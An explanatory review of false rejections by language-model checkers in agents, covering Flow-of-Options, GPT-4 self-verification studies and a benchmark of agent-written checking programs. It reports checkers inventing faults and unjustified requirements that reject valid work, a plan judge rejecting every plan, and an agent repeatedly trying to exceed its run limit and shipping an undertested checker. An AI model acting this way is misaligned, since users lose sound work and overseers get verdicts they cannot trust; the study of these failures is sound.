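# False rejections by self-checking modules in language-model agents, and whether a second verifier reduces them

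## What a self-checking module does and how its mistakes are counted

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions to reach a user's goal. Many agents also contain a checker, a module that inspects a proposed step, plan or result and discards what it judges wrong. A checker can mistakenly let faulty work through (a false acceptance) or discard sound work (a false rejection). False rejections matter most when an agent searches among several possible solutions, because a discarded path is usually never revisited and may have been the best one. The usual remedy is a second verifier, another model that judges the same work or reviews the first checker's verdict. *Flow-of-Options* (2025), which describes an agent for data-science tasks, reported a few wrongly discarded paths and suggested adding a second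 verifier, but did not test one.

### The agent and where its checker sits

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so making it an agent takes additional code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness writes the prompts, runs the tools the model requests, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each turn. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines an agent by what the model does: it selects actions from a predefined set of tools and puts them in order. The reason to have a checker is that each action builds on earlier ones, so one bad action can spoil everything after it.

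In most agents, the checker is another call to a language model with different instructions. If the same model produced the work, the check is a self-check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, distinguish self-checks from checks by another model in the same family and from cross-family verification, where the checker comes from a different family. Exact checkers, such as plan validators and proof checkers, are programs whose verdicts are correct by construction.

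Some checkers review every step, while others run only before certain actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) prints the prompt for a critic that checks every step. The critic reads the history and the proposed action, writes a short critique and answers APPROVE or REJECT. The prompt requires it to approve a repeated action if the earlier attempt failed because of a syntax error that the agent has since fixed, apparently to prevent a false rejection. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate check, run before an action that would change something. The model states what the action should accomplish, then lists concrete ways it could fail before testing any of them. The list comes first because a model that raises and settles doubts together tends to raise only those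 it can easily settle.

A checker can also review a whole plan before the agent executes any of it. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a judge model criticises a complete action sequence and a planner model revises it. A checker can also run after the task is finished, as in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), where it accepts or rejects completed retail and airline tasks. A false rejection at that point discards a whole episode of correct work.

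### Consistency, correctness and value

Whether a rejection is false depends on the question the designer put to the checker, and there are at least three in common use.

The weakest kind of check tests whether the parts are consistent with each other. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) has a typical version, in which a model is given the choices made so far and rates whether any current option contradicts one of them. The check in *Flow-of-Options* is also of this kind. Such checks establish only that the choices are compatible, not that they are good.

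A correctness check goes further and judges whether a step, plan or answer is right. A value estimate predicts how likely the agent is to reach a good result from its current position. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the two separate. In its account, a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will eventually be right. These judgments can disagree, since a solver sometimes reaches the correct answer from an incorrect step and sometimes fails after a correct one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers use the name for models that behave like value functions, so a published error rate for a "process reward model" may refer to either kind of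 judgment.

The Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with the basic operations to make 24, shows the difference between checking a step's correctness and checking its value. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Adding 4 and 8 leaves 7, 8 and 12. The sum is correct and contradicts nothing, but the remaining numbers can't make 24. Dividing 8 by 8 instead leaves 1, 4 and 7, and (7 − 1) × 4 = 24. Rejecting the addition would be a false rejection if the checker judges correctness, but the right decision if it judges value.

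Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, call a partial solution viable if at least one of its continuations solves the problem, and dead otherwise. For an agent that searches, the false rejection that matters is the removal of a viable path, whatever the checker was testing for when it removed it. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, distinguishes three components of Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and extends the promising ones. A state validator checks whether a partial path is valid, a heuristic estimates how promising it is, and a goal test checks whether a finished solution is acceptable. Sharon notes that some earlier formulations combined the heuristic and the goal test.

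### Verdicts that delete and scores that rank

A low score does no lasting damage if the agent only moves the path to the back of the queue, because it can still return to that path when higher-scored ones fail. Pruning removes the path from the search, so the agent neither extends nor tries it. Sharon lists the common forms of pruning, including beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best-scored paths at each level and cannot reconsider the ones it drops.

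The same judgment can be used to rank partial solutions or to filter out invalid ones, and it is easy to move from one use to the other. In one Tree of Thoughts setup, the model labels a partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program converts the labels to scores of 2, 1 and 0 for ranking. Sharon points out that with only two labels, the same method becomes a validity filter.

Qian and colleagues use their puzzle to show why deleting paths needs stronger evidence than ranking them. Suppose a model scores three opening moves 82, 80 and 76, and the move with 76 is the division that leads to 24. If the program only ranks the moves, the error is mild because the agent still reaches the right one after two detours, but if it keeps only the top two, it deletes the only viable path. Asking the model again and averaging its answers reduces random variation but does not remove systematic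 bias. Their method therefore leaves the scores unchanged and deletes a path only when its score is below the highest by more than a margin set on earlier tasks.

### Four measures of error

For a checker that gives yes-or-no verdicts, everything follows from four counts: correct items accepted, correct items rejected, wrong items accepted, wrong items rejected. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the checker rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that it accepts. The precision of rejections looks at the discard pile and gives the share of rejected items that really are wrong. Discrimination, written J, combines the two rates:

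J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) traces this measure, J, to the statistician Youden, who introduced it in 1950. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 the checker rejects correct items at a higher rate than wrong ones. J is useful mainly because a checker can't score well just by being strict. A checker that rejects everything catches every wrong item, but its false rejection rate is 100%, so its J is 0. For this reason, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores checking programs written by agents on the same scale, in per cent.

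J treats the two errors as equally bad. A checker that rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 30% of wrong work has J = 0.6, and so does one with the figures swapped. The two checkers are not equivalent in a search because, as Phua and colleagues argue, pruning a viable branch removes it permanently, whereas missing a dead end only wastes time, so J is best read alongside the false rejection rate.

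*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* gives enough counts to compute all four measures on real tasks. Its checker rejected 16 of 92 correct retail episodes and 83 of 137 invalid ones, for a false rejection rate of 17%, a false acceptance rate of 39%, a J of 0.43, and a precision of rejections of 84% (83 of 99). On a small sample of airline tasks, it rejected 7 of 17 correct episodes and 25 of 41 invalid ones. The false rejection rate was more than twice as high there, at 41%, and J was only 0.20. The precision of rejections fell only to 78%, because invalid episodes made up a larger share of the airline tasks.

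Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Lu and colleagues count acceptance as the positive verdict, so their false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Rad and colleagues follow the same convention, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors. Phua and colleagues treat the checker as a detector of dead ends, so their false positive is a viable state that the search wrongly abandons, which the others would call a false negative. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) also uses "false positive" for a correct database query that a model flags as defective. *E-valuator* (2025) uses "false alarm rate" for how often a checker flags a successful run as unsuccessful. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", used in *Are LLMs Reliable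 Code Reviewers?* (2026), avoid this ambiguity.

"Precision" is also ambiguous. Lu and colleagues use it to mean the share of accepted answers that are correct. By that definition, precision for the retail episodes above would be 58%, whereas the share of rejections that are correct is 84%.

### Why better generators make rejections less trustworthy

Suppose an agent produces 100 steps, of which 80 are correct, and its checker rejects 10% of the correct steps and 70% of the wrong ones. The checker then rejects 8 correct steps and 14 wrong ones, so 8 of its 22 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes, which is far more than most people would guess from the 10% rate.

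If the model that generates the steps improves so that 95 of 100 are correct, and the checker stays the same, the checker rejects on average 9.5 correct steps and 3.5 wrong ones. False rejections now make up 73% of all its rejections.

| Measure | 80 of 100 steps correct | 95 of 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Discrimination J | 0.6 | 0.6 |
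| Precision of rejections | 64% | 27% |

Nothing about the checker has changed. There are simply more correct steps for it to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch. If p is the share of steps that are correct, r the false rejection rate and c the share of wrong steps that the checker catches, then the share of rejections that are mistakes is

rp / (rp + c(1 − p))

With the rates in the example, most rejections are mistaken once more than 87.5% of steps are correct. To keep the share of mistaken rejections at 36% with the better generator, the checker would have to cut its false rejection rate from 10% to about 2%.

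Real figures can be similar to the invented ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic answer checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Phua and colleagues deliberately added errors to an exact checker for logic puzzles, so that it wrongly rejected about 1.2% of viable states but still caught the dead ones. About 15% of its rejections were mistakes.

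The example probably understates the share of rejections that are mistakes, because it keeps the checker's error rates fixed while the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, whose errors are presumably harder to spot. If the catch rate in the example fell from 70% to 17% as the generator improved to 95 correct steps, more than nine in ten rejections would be mistakes.

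### Why false rejections are hard to see

A false acceptance tends to be noticed because the agent acts on the bad step, and then the code crashes or the final answer is wrong. After a false rejection, the agent never tries the discarded step, so no failure occurs or appears in the log. In the cases that *Flow-of-Options* mentions, the agent went on to other paths and still produced some working solution each time, so the runs looked like successes.

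Inspecting the accepted work does not reveal much about false rejections either. In the example with 80 correct steps, the checker accepts 72 correct steps and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted steps are correct, up from 80% before checking. If the false rejection rate triples to 30%, the checker accepts 56 correct steps and 6 wrong ones, and 90% of the accepted steps are still correct. An operator who looks only at those steps would hardly notice the loss of 16 more correct ones. Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's benefit as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of the solver alone. By that measure, the benefit falls only from 12 points to 10.

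Counting false rejections therefore requires knowing whether the rejected items were actually correct. This is feasible for finished work. The retail episodes had already run to the end, so the researchers could compare each verdict with the benchmark's result. For a step near the start of a long task, someone has to continue from the rejected step to see the result, which is the work that pruning is meant to avoid.

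Tests of the checker can also miss the problem if they share its assumptions. Yin and colleagues describe an agent, built on the model GPT-6-astra, that had to write a checking program for a credit-card task at a bank. The agent left a harmless read-only query off the program's list of permitted tools, although the task allowed it. The agent's own trial solution omitted the same query, so it could not have exposed the error. The agent also ran out of its budget for test runs before it had seen any correct solution pass. It noted that this part of the testing was incomplete and delivered the program anyway. The program then rejected all nine valid solutions that the researchers had held back.

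## The consistency checker in Flow-of-Options

*Flow-of-Options*, by Lakshmi Nair, Ian Trase and Mark Kim of the company Flagship Pioneering, describes an agent that designs machine-learning programs. The user supplies a dataset and a goal, such as predicting wild blueberry yields, and the agent writes and tests code for it. The researchers built the agent because language models tend to choose the same few methods, above all random forests (which combine many decision trees), even when they can use others. The agent has the model list several options for each step before writing any code, and then tests combinations of those options.

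### How the agent searches

A planner, which is a prompted language model, first writes a detailed plan. Another call to the model ranks the steps by their effect on accuracy, and the agent keeps only the n most important. For each of these, an option generator proposes k ways to carry out the step. Ordinary code then arranges the options in a network of n layers and connects every option in one layer to every option in the next. A walk takes one option from each layer, so the network contains kⁿ walks.

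The main experiments used GPT-4o. General data-science tasks used k = 4 and n = 2, which gives 16 possible walks, and drug-chemistry tasks used k = 3 and n = 3, which gives 27. In both cases, the agent ran five iterations of three walks, for a total of 15.

For each walk, the agent writes a program, fixes any errors, runs it and records a score R, such as accuracy. Each connection between two options u and v has a value r(u, v), which starts at a small fixed number. After a run, the agent updates every connection in the walk:

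r(u, v) ← max(r(u, v), R)

The value of an option is the highest value among the connections leading into it. For example, a set of input features that does badly with one model and well with another keeps the good score. The authors prefer this rule to the averaging common in tree searches because they want to find the best combination of options.

In the first two iterations, the agent draws walks from all the options. From the third iteration on, it draws only from the better-scoring half of the options at each step, called the beam, so later walks recombine options that have already done well.

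### The check and its prompt

The agent needs a checker because the network connects all the options, including ones that conflict. The option generator is prompted to avoid conflicts with earlier steps, but each earlier step has several alternatives, and an option that suits one may conflict with another. In the paper's example, a walk that picks a random forest at one step should not name a different model later.

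Before running a walk, the agent passes it to a consistency checker. If the checker finds a contradiction, the agent drops the walk and draws a new one. When the contradiction is real, the agent avoids running a muddled program and can try a better walk instead.

The checker receives a plan and one new step, and answers "yes" if the new step contradicts any previous step and "no" if it doesn't. Its prompt, printed in the appendix, gives two examples of a contradiction, which are a new step that refers to a different model from the earlier steps and one that refers to a different feature.

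The prompt covers one step at a time, so checking a walk presumably takes several calls, and one mistaken "yes" is enough to discard the walk. If each call had a 10% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction, independently of the others, two calls would reject 19% of consistent walks and three would reject 27%.

Flow-of-Options doesn't analyse what causes false rejections, but the two examples in the prompt could easily produce some. Suppose the first step chooses a random forest and the second combines it with another model to improve the predictions. The second step refers to a different model, as in the first example, yet the two steps are consistent. Similarly, a step that computes a new feature from existing ones refers to a feature that earlier steps didn't mention. The prompt gives no example of a harmless difference and omits the task description, which might show that a difference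 was intended.

The checker doesn't always seem to apply the examples so literally. In one of the paper's tasks, which involved grouping patients by gene activity, the plan suggested an algorithm "such as KMeans", but the agent also explored agglomerative clustering.

Each walk contains only two or three choices, which should also help the checker, although it has to read the plan around them too. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) notes that language models can often judge whether a small set of claims is consistent, but become less reliable when they judge many at once.

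### What the authors report

Flow-of-Options mentions false rejections in a list of limitations in its appendix. It reports only "a few cases" and notes that the agent still found some working solution each time, but warns that the mistake could leave "viable and promising paths" unexplored. It suggests that an additional "evaluator" model to verify the checker's response "may help mitigate this issue".

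The paper doesn't report a false rejection rate or the total number of walks the checker rejected. It doesn't describe any of the wrongly rejected paths or compare results with the checker on and off. It also doesn't specify whether the evaluator would see every verdict or only the rejections, or which verdict would stand if the two models disagreed. This last omission matters because the rule for combining verdicts largely determines what a second verifier can achieve.

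The network diagrams in *Flow-of-Options* give the value −1000 to every path the agent never explored, whether the checker rejected the path or the agent never sampled it, so they can't be used to count the checker's errors.

The appendix also describes a trial with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on three drug-chemistry tasks. The authors say that GPT-3.5 checked consistency successfully and mainly had trouble writing code. They give no error rate for its checks either, so the trial can't show whether it made more false rejections than GPT-4o.

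On the 16 data-science tasks, the agent had an average rank of 1.44 among seven systems and produced working code every time. False rejections evidently didn't keep it from performing well. But the ranking only compares the agent with other systems, so it doesn't show whether a walk the checker discarded would have scored higher than the one the agent chose.

*Flow-of-Options* first appeared in February 2025 and was revised in May. According to the revised abstract, the code is public. Neither that abstract nor the one in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, mentions a second evaluator. The authors' conference slides show a planner, an option generator and a plan executor, but no second evaluator. Abstracts and slides leave out many details, so the released code could still contain one.

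### What a false rejection costs among 16 walks

A simplified version of the data-science setting shows how much a false rejection can matter. Suppose that all 16 walks are consistent, that exactly one of them is the best, and that each of the 15 draws is equally likely to pick any walk. If the checker makes no mistakes, the chance that the agent tries the best walk at least once is

1 − (15/16)¹⁵ ≈ 62%

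The agent misses it 38% of the time because draws can repeat. On average, 15 draws reach only about ten different walks.

Now suppose that the checker has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the best walk each time it comes up, but always accepts the others. The chance of trying the best walk falls to

1 − (1 − 0.8/16)¹⁵ ≈ 54%

This formula counts a rejected draw as one of the 15, but the real agent replaces it with another, which raises the result by less than half a percentage point.

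If the checker rejects the best walk every time, the chance is 0%, however many draws the agent makes.

The result also depends on how often the checker rejects the other walks. If it rejects each of the 16 walks at the same 20% rate and the agent replaces each rejected draw, the walks that run are still a uniform sample. The chance of trying the best one returns to 62%, and the only extra work is about four more draws and the calls to check them.

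| Checker's mistakes | Chance that the best walk runs |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Rejects every walk 20% of the time; the agent replaces rejected draws | 62% |
| Rejects only the best walk, 20% of the time | 54% |
| Always rejects the best walk | 0% |

The harm from false rejections depends on whether the checker's errors are random or systematic. A random error does little harm here because the same walk can come up again and pass. Drawing the walk again doesn't help if something in its wording causes the checker to reject it every time. Flow-of-Options doesn't report whether any wrongly rejected walks passed on a later attempt.

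The calculation also leaves out the checker's benefits. If four of the 16 walks were inconsistent and the checker caught all of them, the 15 runs would be spread over only 12 walks. The chance of trying the best one would then rise from 62% to 73%, provided the checker never rejected it.

Repeated draws do more damage in this example than random false rejections. If the agent never ran the same walk twice, 15 runs would include the best of 16 walks 94% of the time. The authors recognise this problem and suggest tracking the walks already explored. But if the agent also marked rejected walks as explored, one random false rejection would rule out a walk permanently. With a 20% chance of rejecting the best walk, the agent would then try it only 75% of the time. The authors also suggest giving unexplored paths more weight, which would bring rejected walks back to the checker more often.

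### What happens to an option that never runs

The 16-walk example treats all draws alike, but the real agent narrows its beam after six walks, so false rejections can also affect which options stay in the search. Flow-of-Options doesn't measure this effect. The derivation below is based on the paper's update rule and settings.

An option gets a score only when the agent runs a walk that contains it. If the checker rejects every walk containing an option, that option keeps its starting value, which is lower than the score of any option that has run. When the agent then narrows the beam from four options per step to two, the untested option almost certainly drops out. It could survive only if the first six walks all used the same option at that step, which would happen less than once in 200 runs.

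The loss can carry over to other tasks. After development, the agent stores the plan, the network and the best score as a case, which it can retrieve for similar tasks. When it develops a stored network further, it adds new options and removes two low-value ones per step to keep the network small. An option that has never run has the lowest value, so the agent removes it first. The authors acknowledge that pruning may remove some options from the agent's memory, but consider two per step a good balance.

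Even if the option remains in the stored network, the agent may never use it again. In deployment, the cheap mode for new tasks, the agent adapts a stored case, generates no new options and follows only the highest-valued option at each step. This takes less than a minute and costs about 3 cents per task, compared with 13 minutes and 62 cents for development. The agent ran in development mode on seven of the data-science tasks and in deployment mode on the other nine. An option wrongly excluded during development therefore could not be tried on a later task that reused the same case.

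During deployment, the agent also has no other walk to try if the checker makes a mistake. Each step has only one option, so the network contains a single walk, and drawing again would produce the same one. The paper doesn't describe what the agent would do in that situation, though it reports working code in every deployment.

There is a good deal to set against this, because an option can earn its score in other combinations. In the 16-walk network, each option belongs to four walks. Suppose that the checker always rejects some of those four but accepts the other 12 walks in the network. The chance that the option is still untested when the beam narrows is then as follows:

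| Walks through the option that the checker always rejects | Chance that the option is untested after six runs |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 18% |
| 1 of 4 | 26% |
| 2 of 4 | 40% |
| 3 of 4 | 62% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% |

Losing one walk raises the risk only from 18% to 26%. With three layers of three options, each option belongs to nine walks, so it has more chances to get a score. But if the checker wrongly rejects a pair of options as incompatible, it blocks all three walks that contain the pair.

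The max rule also helps, because a rejection doesn't lower an option's score and one good result in any combination is enough to keep the option in the beam. Suppose both options in the best walk have scored well in other combinations and survive the narrowing. The agent then makes nine more draws from only four walks. Its chance of running the best walk at least once is 92% if the checker accepts it, and 87% if the checker rejects it at random 20% of the time. If the checker always rejects that pair, the agent never runs it.

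The options at greatest risk are therefore those whose wording looks like a contradiction whatever comes before them. An option that combines several models could be one of these, since it will mention a different model from almost any earlier choice. A plain random forest is much less likely to be wrongly rejected. If the checker makes this kind of mistake, it works against the system's purpose of getting the language model to try something other than its usual methods.

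## How checkers reject sound plans and finished tasks

Early studies of self-checks on plans used puzzles, where false rejections are easiest to count because a short program can determine whether a solution is right. Later studies used customer-service and programming tasks, for which a benchmark provides the correct verdict. The measured false rejection rates range from 2% to 97%, and much of that spread depends on which solutions the checker judged and how much information it had.

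### Faults that were not there

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the solver colours each point in a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack a set of blocks by moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and facts renamed to unrelated words such as "succumb" and "pain".

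For each verdict, GPT-4 received the problem and a proposed solution in a fresh query. Exact checkers supplied the ground truth: a symbolic mathematics library for the arithmetic, a loop over all the connections for the colourings, and the plan validator VAL for the plans. The researchers also ran a complete agent on 100 problems of each kind. GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it and, if it rejected the solution, tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison run, an exact checker replaced GPT-4's self-check and reported the first error it found.

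| Problem | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Solved in a single attempt | Solved with self-check | Solved with exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 10.4% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 6.5% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 18.6% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

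On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the solutions were correct (J was −0.02 and 0.02). Its accuracy was still 72% and 80%, because most of the test solutions were wrong. A checker that rejected every solution would have scored 76% and 79%.

The self-check did the most damage in graph colouring, where it cut the number of solved problems from 16 to 2. After rejecting a correct colouring, GPT-4 kept revising and usually ended with a worse one when it ran out of rounds. An exact checker can't cause this loss, since it accepts every correct first attempt. In Blocksworld the self-check helped, because the extra attempts solved more problems than the false rejections lost. The drop from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24 is only two problems, too few to mean much.

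The exact checker's reliability mattered more than the detail in its criticism. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times and used the exact checker to pick out a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the problems in the four categories, respectively.

GPT-4's written criticisms show that many of its false rejections in graph colouring came from invented faults. It typically picked two points of the same colour and wrongly stated that they were connected, which is enough to reject a colouring. In its criticisms of 100 correct colourings, it invented a connection in 72 and misstated a colour in 29, and only two criticisms contained neither error. With 100 random colourings, which contain many real conflicts, 66 criticisms contained neither error. GPT-4 was therefore most likely to invent a fault when the colouring had none.

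Some of GPT-4's errors in the Game of 24 were arithmetic mistakes. It computed the value 24 for 816 of 1,000 correct expressions but accepted only 791, so it rejected at least 25 after computing the right value.

In the planning puzzles, GPT-4 misjudged preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action is possible. The two versions of Blocksworld have the same logic, but changing the words raised the false rejection rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. This suggests that GPT-4 relied more on its familiarity with blocks and stacks than on the rules in the prompt.

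Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced false rejections to 4.3% in the Game of 24, 60.2% in graph colouring and 72.8% in Mystery Blocksworld. In ordinary Blocksworld, false rejections rose to 23.9%, while false acceptances fell from 18.6% to 7.6%. With step-by-step checking, the agent solved 32% of the Game of 24 problems, close to the 38% it solved with an exact checker, but none of the graph colouring problems.

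The improvement in the Game of 24 may not come entirely from the step-by-step reasoning, because the step-by-step prompt also lists the only numbers an expression may use. The original prompt, as printed in the appendix, refers to "the given numbers" without listing them.

These experiments are now history. They describe a model from 2023, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models.

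### Why an earlier study found the opposite problem

The year before, the same group had found very few false rejections in Blocksworld. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) also had GPT-4 check its own plans, with VAL as the ground truth. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans (1.8%) but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones (84%), so the group warned mainly about false acceptances. The agent solved 40% of the problems in a single attempt, 55% with the self-check and 88% with VAL.

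The two studies sampled plans differently, which probably explains part of the contrast. Valmeekam and colleagues scored GPT-4's verdict only on the last plan of each run, and a run ended when GPT-4 accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. If GPT-4 rejected a valid plan in the second round and accepted another in the third, the false rejection was not counted. The 1.8% therefore probably underestimates how often GPT-4 rejected valid plans.

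Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check valid Blocksworld plans. It rejected 22 of the 100 that the researchers had constructed, but only 2 of the 55 that it had written itself.

One explanation is that a model is biased toward its own plans. Another is that the 55 plans had already passed a self-check. They may have been the final plans of the agent with the self-check, which solved exactly 55 of the 100 problems, whereas a single attempt solved only 40. The paper describes them only as a sample of GPT-4's output, so this is uncertain. Either way, a low false rejection rate on a model's own final plans doesn't show how often it would reject a good plan from another source.

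The prompt also affected error rates. The 2023 prompt left the form of the criticism open, while the later one required a fixed format. False acceptances of GPT-4's own invalid plans fell from 38 of 45 with the first prompt to 17 of 45 with the second. In another variation, Stechly and colleagues asked for the reasons before the verdict instead of after it. This mostly made the checker more lenient, lowering the false rejection rate across all their Blocksworld plans from 15.5% to 8.4% but raising the false acceptance rate from 18.6% to 22.1%.

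### Too little evidence to judge finished work

A checker can also reject correct work because it sees too little of it. The final verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* is a likely example. It judges simulated customer-service episodes in which an agent talks to a customer and changes database records. The verifier is the same model that did the work, but it receives at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and cannot access the database. The program rejects the episode if the verifier's reply contains the word "INCOMPLETE".

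The benchmark's hidden test determines which episodes are correct. The verifier rejected 17% of correct retail episodes and 41% of correct airline ones. The airline figure is based on only 17 correct episodes from six tasks, which is too few to conclude that airline work is harder to check.

The study doesn't analyse what caused the false rejections, but the verifier's limited view could easily produce them. Suppose an agent makes a correct exchange early in a conversation and then answers several further questions. The exchange is in the database, but the last eight messages may not mention it. A long confirmation could also lose its most important detail at the 300-character limit.

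The researchers also tested the verifier in a fuller system with a plan, repairs and memory. There it rejected only 5 of 51 correct retail episodes (10%), but it also caught a smaller share of the invalid ones, 42% compared with 61% for the verifier alone. Its J was 0.32, down from 0.43. The lower false rejection rate therefore didn't mean that the verifier was better at telling correct episodes from invalid ones, although the two systems produced different sets of episodes.

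The verifier adds less than one cent to the cost of each episode, and the study estimates that its value is much higher. But the estimate counts a correct episode as a success even if the verifier rejected it. The study acknowledges that a full accounting would include the loss from withholding correct results.

The published counts allow a rough correction. Among 229 retail episodes, the verifier rejected 16 correct ones and 83 invalid ones. Suppose that a correct result is worth V, that each accepted invalid result costs L, and that a rejected correct result is a total loss. Leaving aside its running cost, the verifier then pays for itself if

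83L > 16V, or L > 0.19V

For the airline episodes, the threshold is 0.28V. Many businesses would easily meet this condition, since a wrong refund may cost more than a right one earns, but they wouldn't always meet it within the study's range of values. With V at $20 and L at $2, false rejections would cost about $1.40 per retail episode, and the avoided false acceptances would save only $0.72.

Rejecting a finished task also doesn't undo the agent's actions. The agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order, so if someone trusts a false rejection and repeats the task, the customer could get a second refund.

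### Requirements that the task does not contain

Some checkers reject work for failing to meet a condition that nobody set. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a clear case from a small pilot of an agent with several layers of checks. The agent used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to answer five questions that each required four linked facts. It first wrote a plan of searches. The plan went through ordinary program checks, and then a plan judge, the same model with a different prompt, decided whether the steps would answer the question if each one succeeded.

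The judge rejected all five plans, repeatedly objecting that "the plan does not guarantee that X is the same as Y". As Afoud and Wu point out, no plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no rewritten plan could pass. After two more attempts, the agent stopped planning and worked on the question directly.

The pilot had no ground truth for the plans, so it can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate, and the plans may well have been bad. Only 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. One executed plan searched for a person in its second step and then treated the result as a region in the third. An objection about whether X was the same as Y would have been fair there, but the judge's standard would also rule out a good plan.

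The pilot also had a judge for final answers. Afoud and Wu never saw it reject a correct answer, but they note that it could. On average, the agent found only 67% of the paragraphs it needed, so the judge might reject a correct answer because the supporting text was missing.

Yin and colleagues found many more unjustified requirements in checkers written as programs. In their benchmark, a model receives a task's instructions and environment, but no reference solution, and must write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. These programs run like exact checkers, but their verdicts can be wrong because a language model decided what to test.

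The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test solutions, of which 1,566 are valid. Each task's original checking program supplies the ground truth. The researchers first audited these programs and dropped 45 of the initial 267 tasks because of defects in the source material.

Across 19 models, the generated programs rejected between 21% and 71% of the valid solutions. They gave no result for some others, for instance because they crashed or timed out. They rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, averaged over tasks. Acceptance of valid solutions varied by kind of task, averaging 79% when the program only had to check which tools the agent called and with what inputs, 40% for changes to software, and 28% when success depended on how the agent had changed its environment.

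To find the causes, the researchers read selected programs that GPT-6-astra had written and the records of how it wrote them. They blamed a check only if it rejected something the task's public rules allowed. They traced 119 false rejections to 16 programs.

| Unjustified check | Programs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids changes to ordinary source files | 3 | 12 |
| Accepts only some permitted ways of writing a value | 5 | 35 |
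| Rejects permitted tool calls by the user | 3 | 27 |
| Leaves a permitted read-only query off the list of allowed tools | 2 | 18 |
| Leaves an item out of a category | 3 | 27 |

The checks often began as sensible precautions. In one programming task, GPT-6-astra wrote a program that banned changes to any file named `__init__.py`, to stop solutions from tampering with the test files. Ordinary source files can have that name too, and all four valid solutions changed one, so the program rejected them before running any of their code. Another program by the same model, written in a different harness, protected the test files without the ban. It accepted all four valid solutions and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

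In a shopping task, the program had to find an order containing three office items. It identified them with a keyword list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

GPT-6-astra had tried to test all 16 programs, but in eight cases its trial solutions did not trigger the faulty check. For the programming task, for example, it fixed several technical problems until its valid example passed and its invalid ones failed. The valid example changed a different file, so it did not trigger the ban. In the other eight cases, including the credit-card program described earlier, no valid solution passed in the model's tests, and it reported this in its final message.

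More reasoning effort didn't solve the problem. The model could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, and at high effort it often used up these runs while exploring. In the simpler of two harnesses, it tried to exceed the limit on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, it reached the limit before writing the first version of the checking program.

The researchers chose these cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the table doesn't show how common each fault is. The programming example shows that a checker can sometimes drop an unjustified requirement without letting more bad work through.

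### Programs that reject every solution

False rejections in this benchmark were concentrated in programs that reject every test solution for their task, valid or not. Yin and colleagues call these programs "all-reject". In an earlier export of the results, which kept every verdict for nine models, all-reject programs produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

A separate set of programs written by GPT-6-astra showed the same pattern under four combinations of harness and reasoning effort. Under one combination, 75 of the 222 programs were all-reject, and they accounted for 551 of the 587 false rejections.

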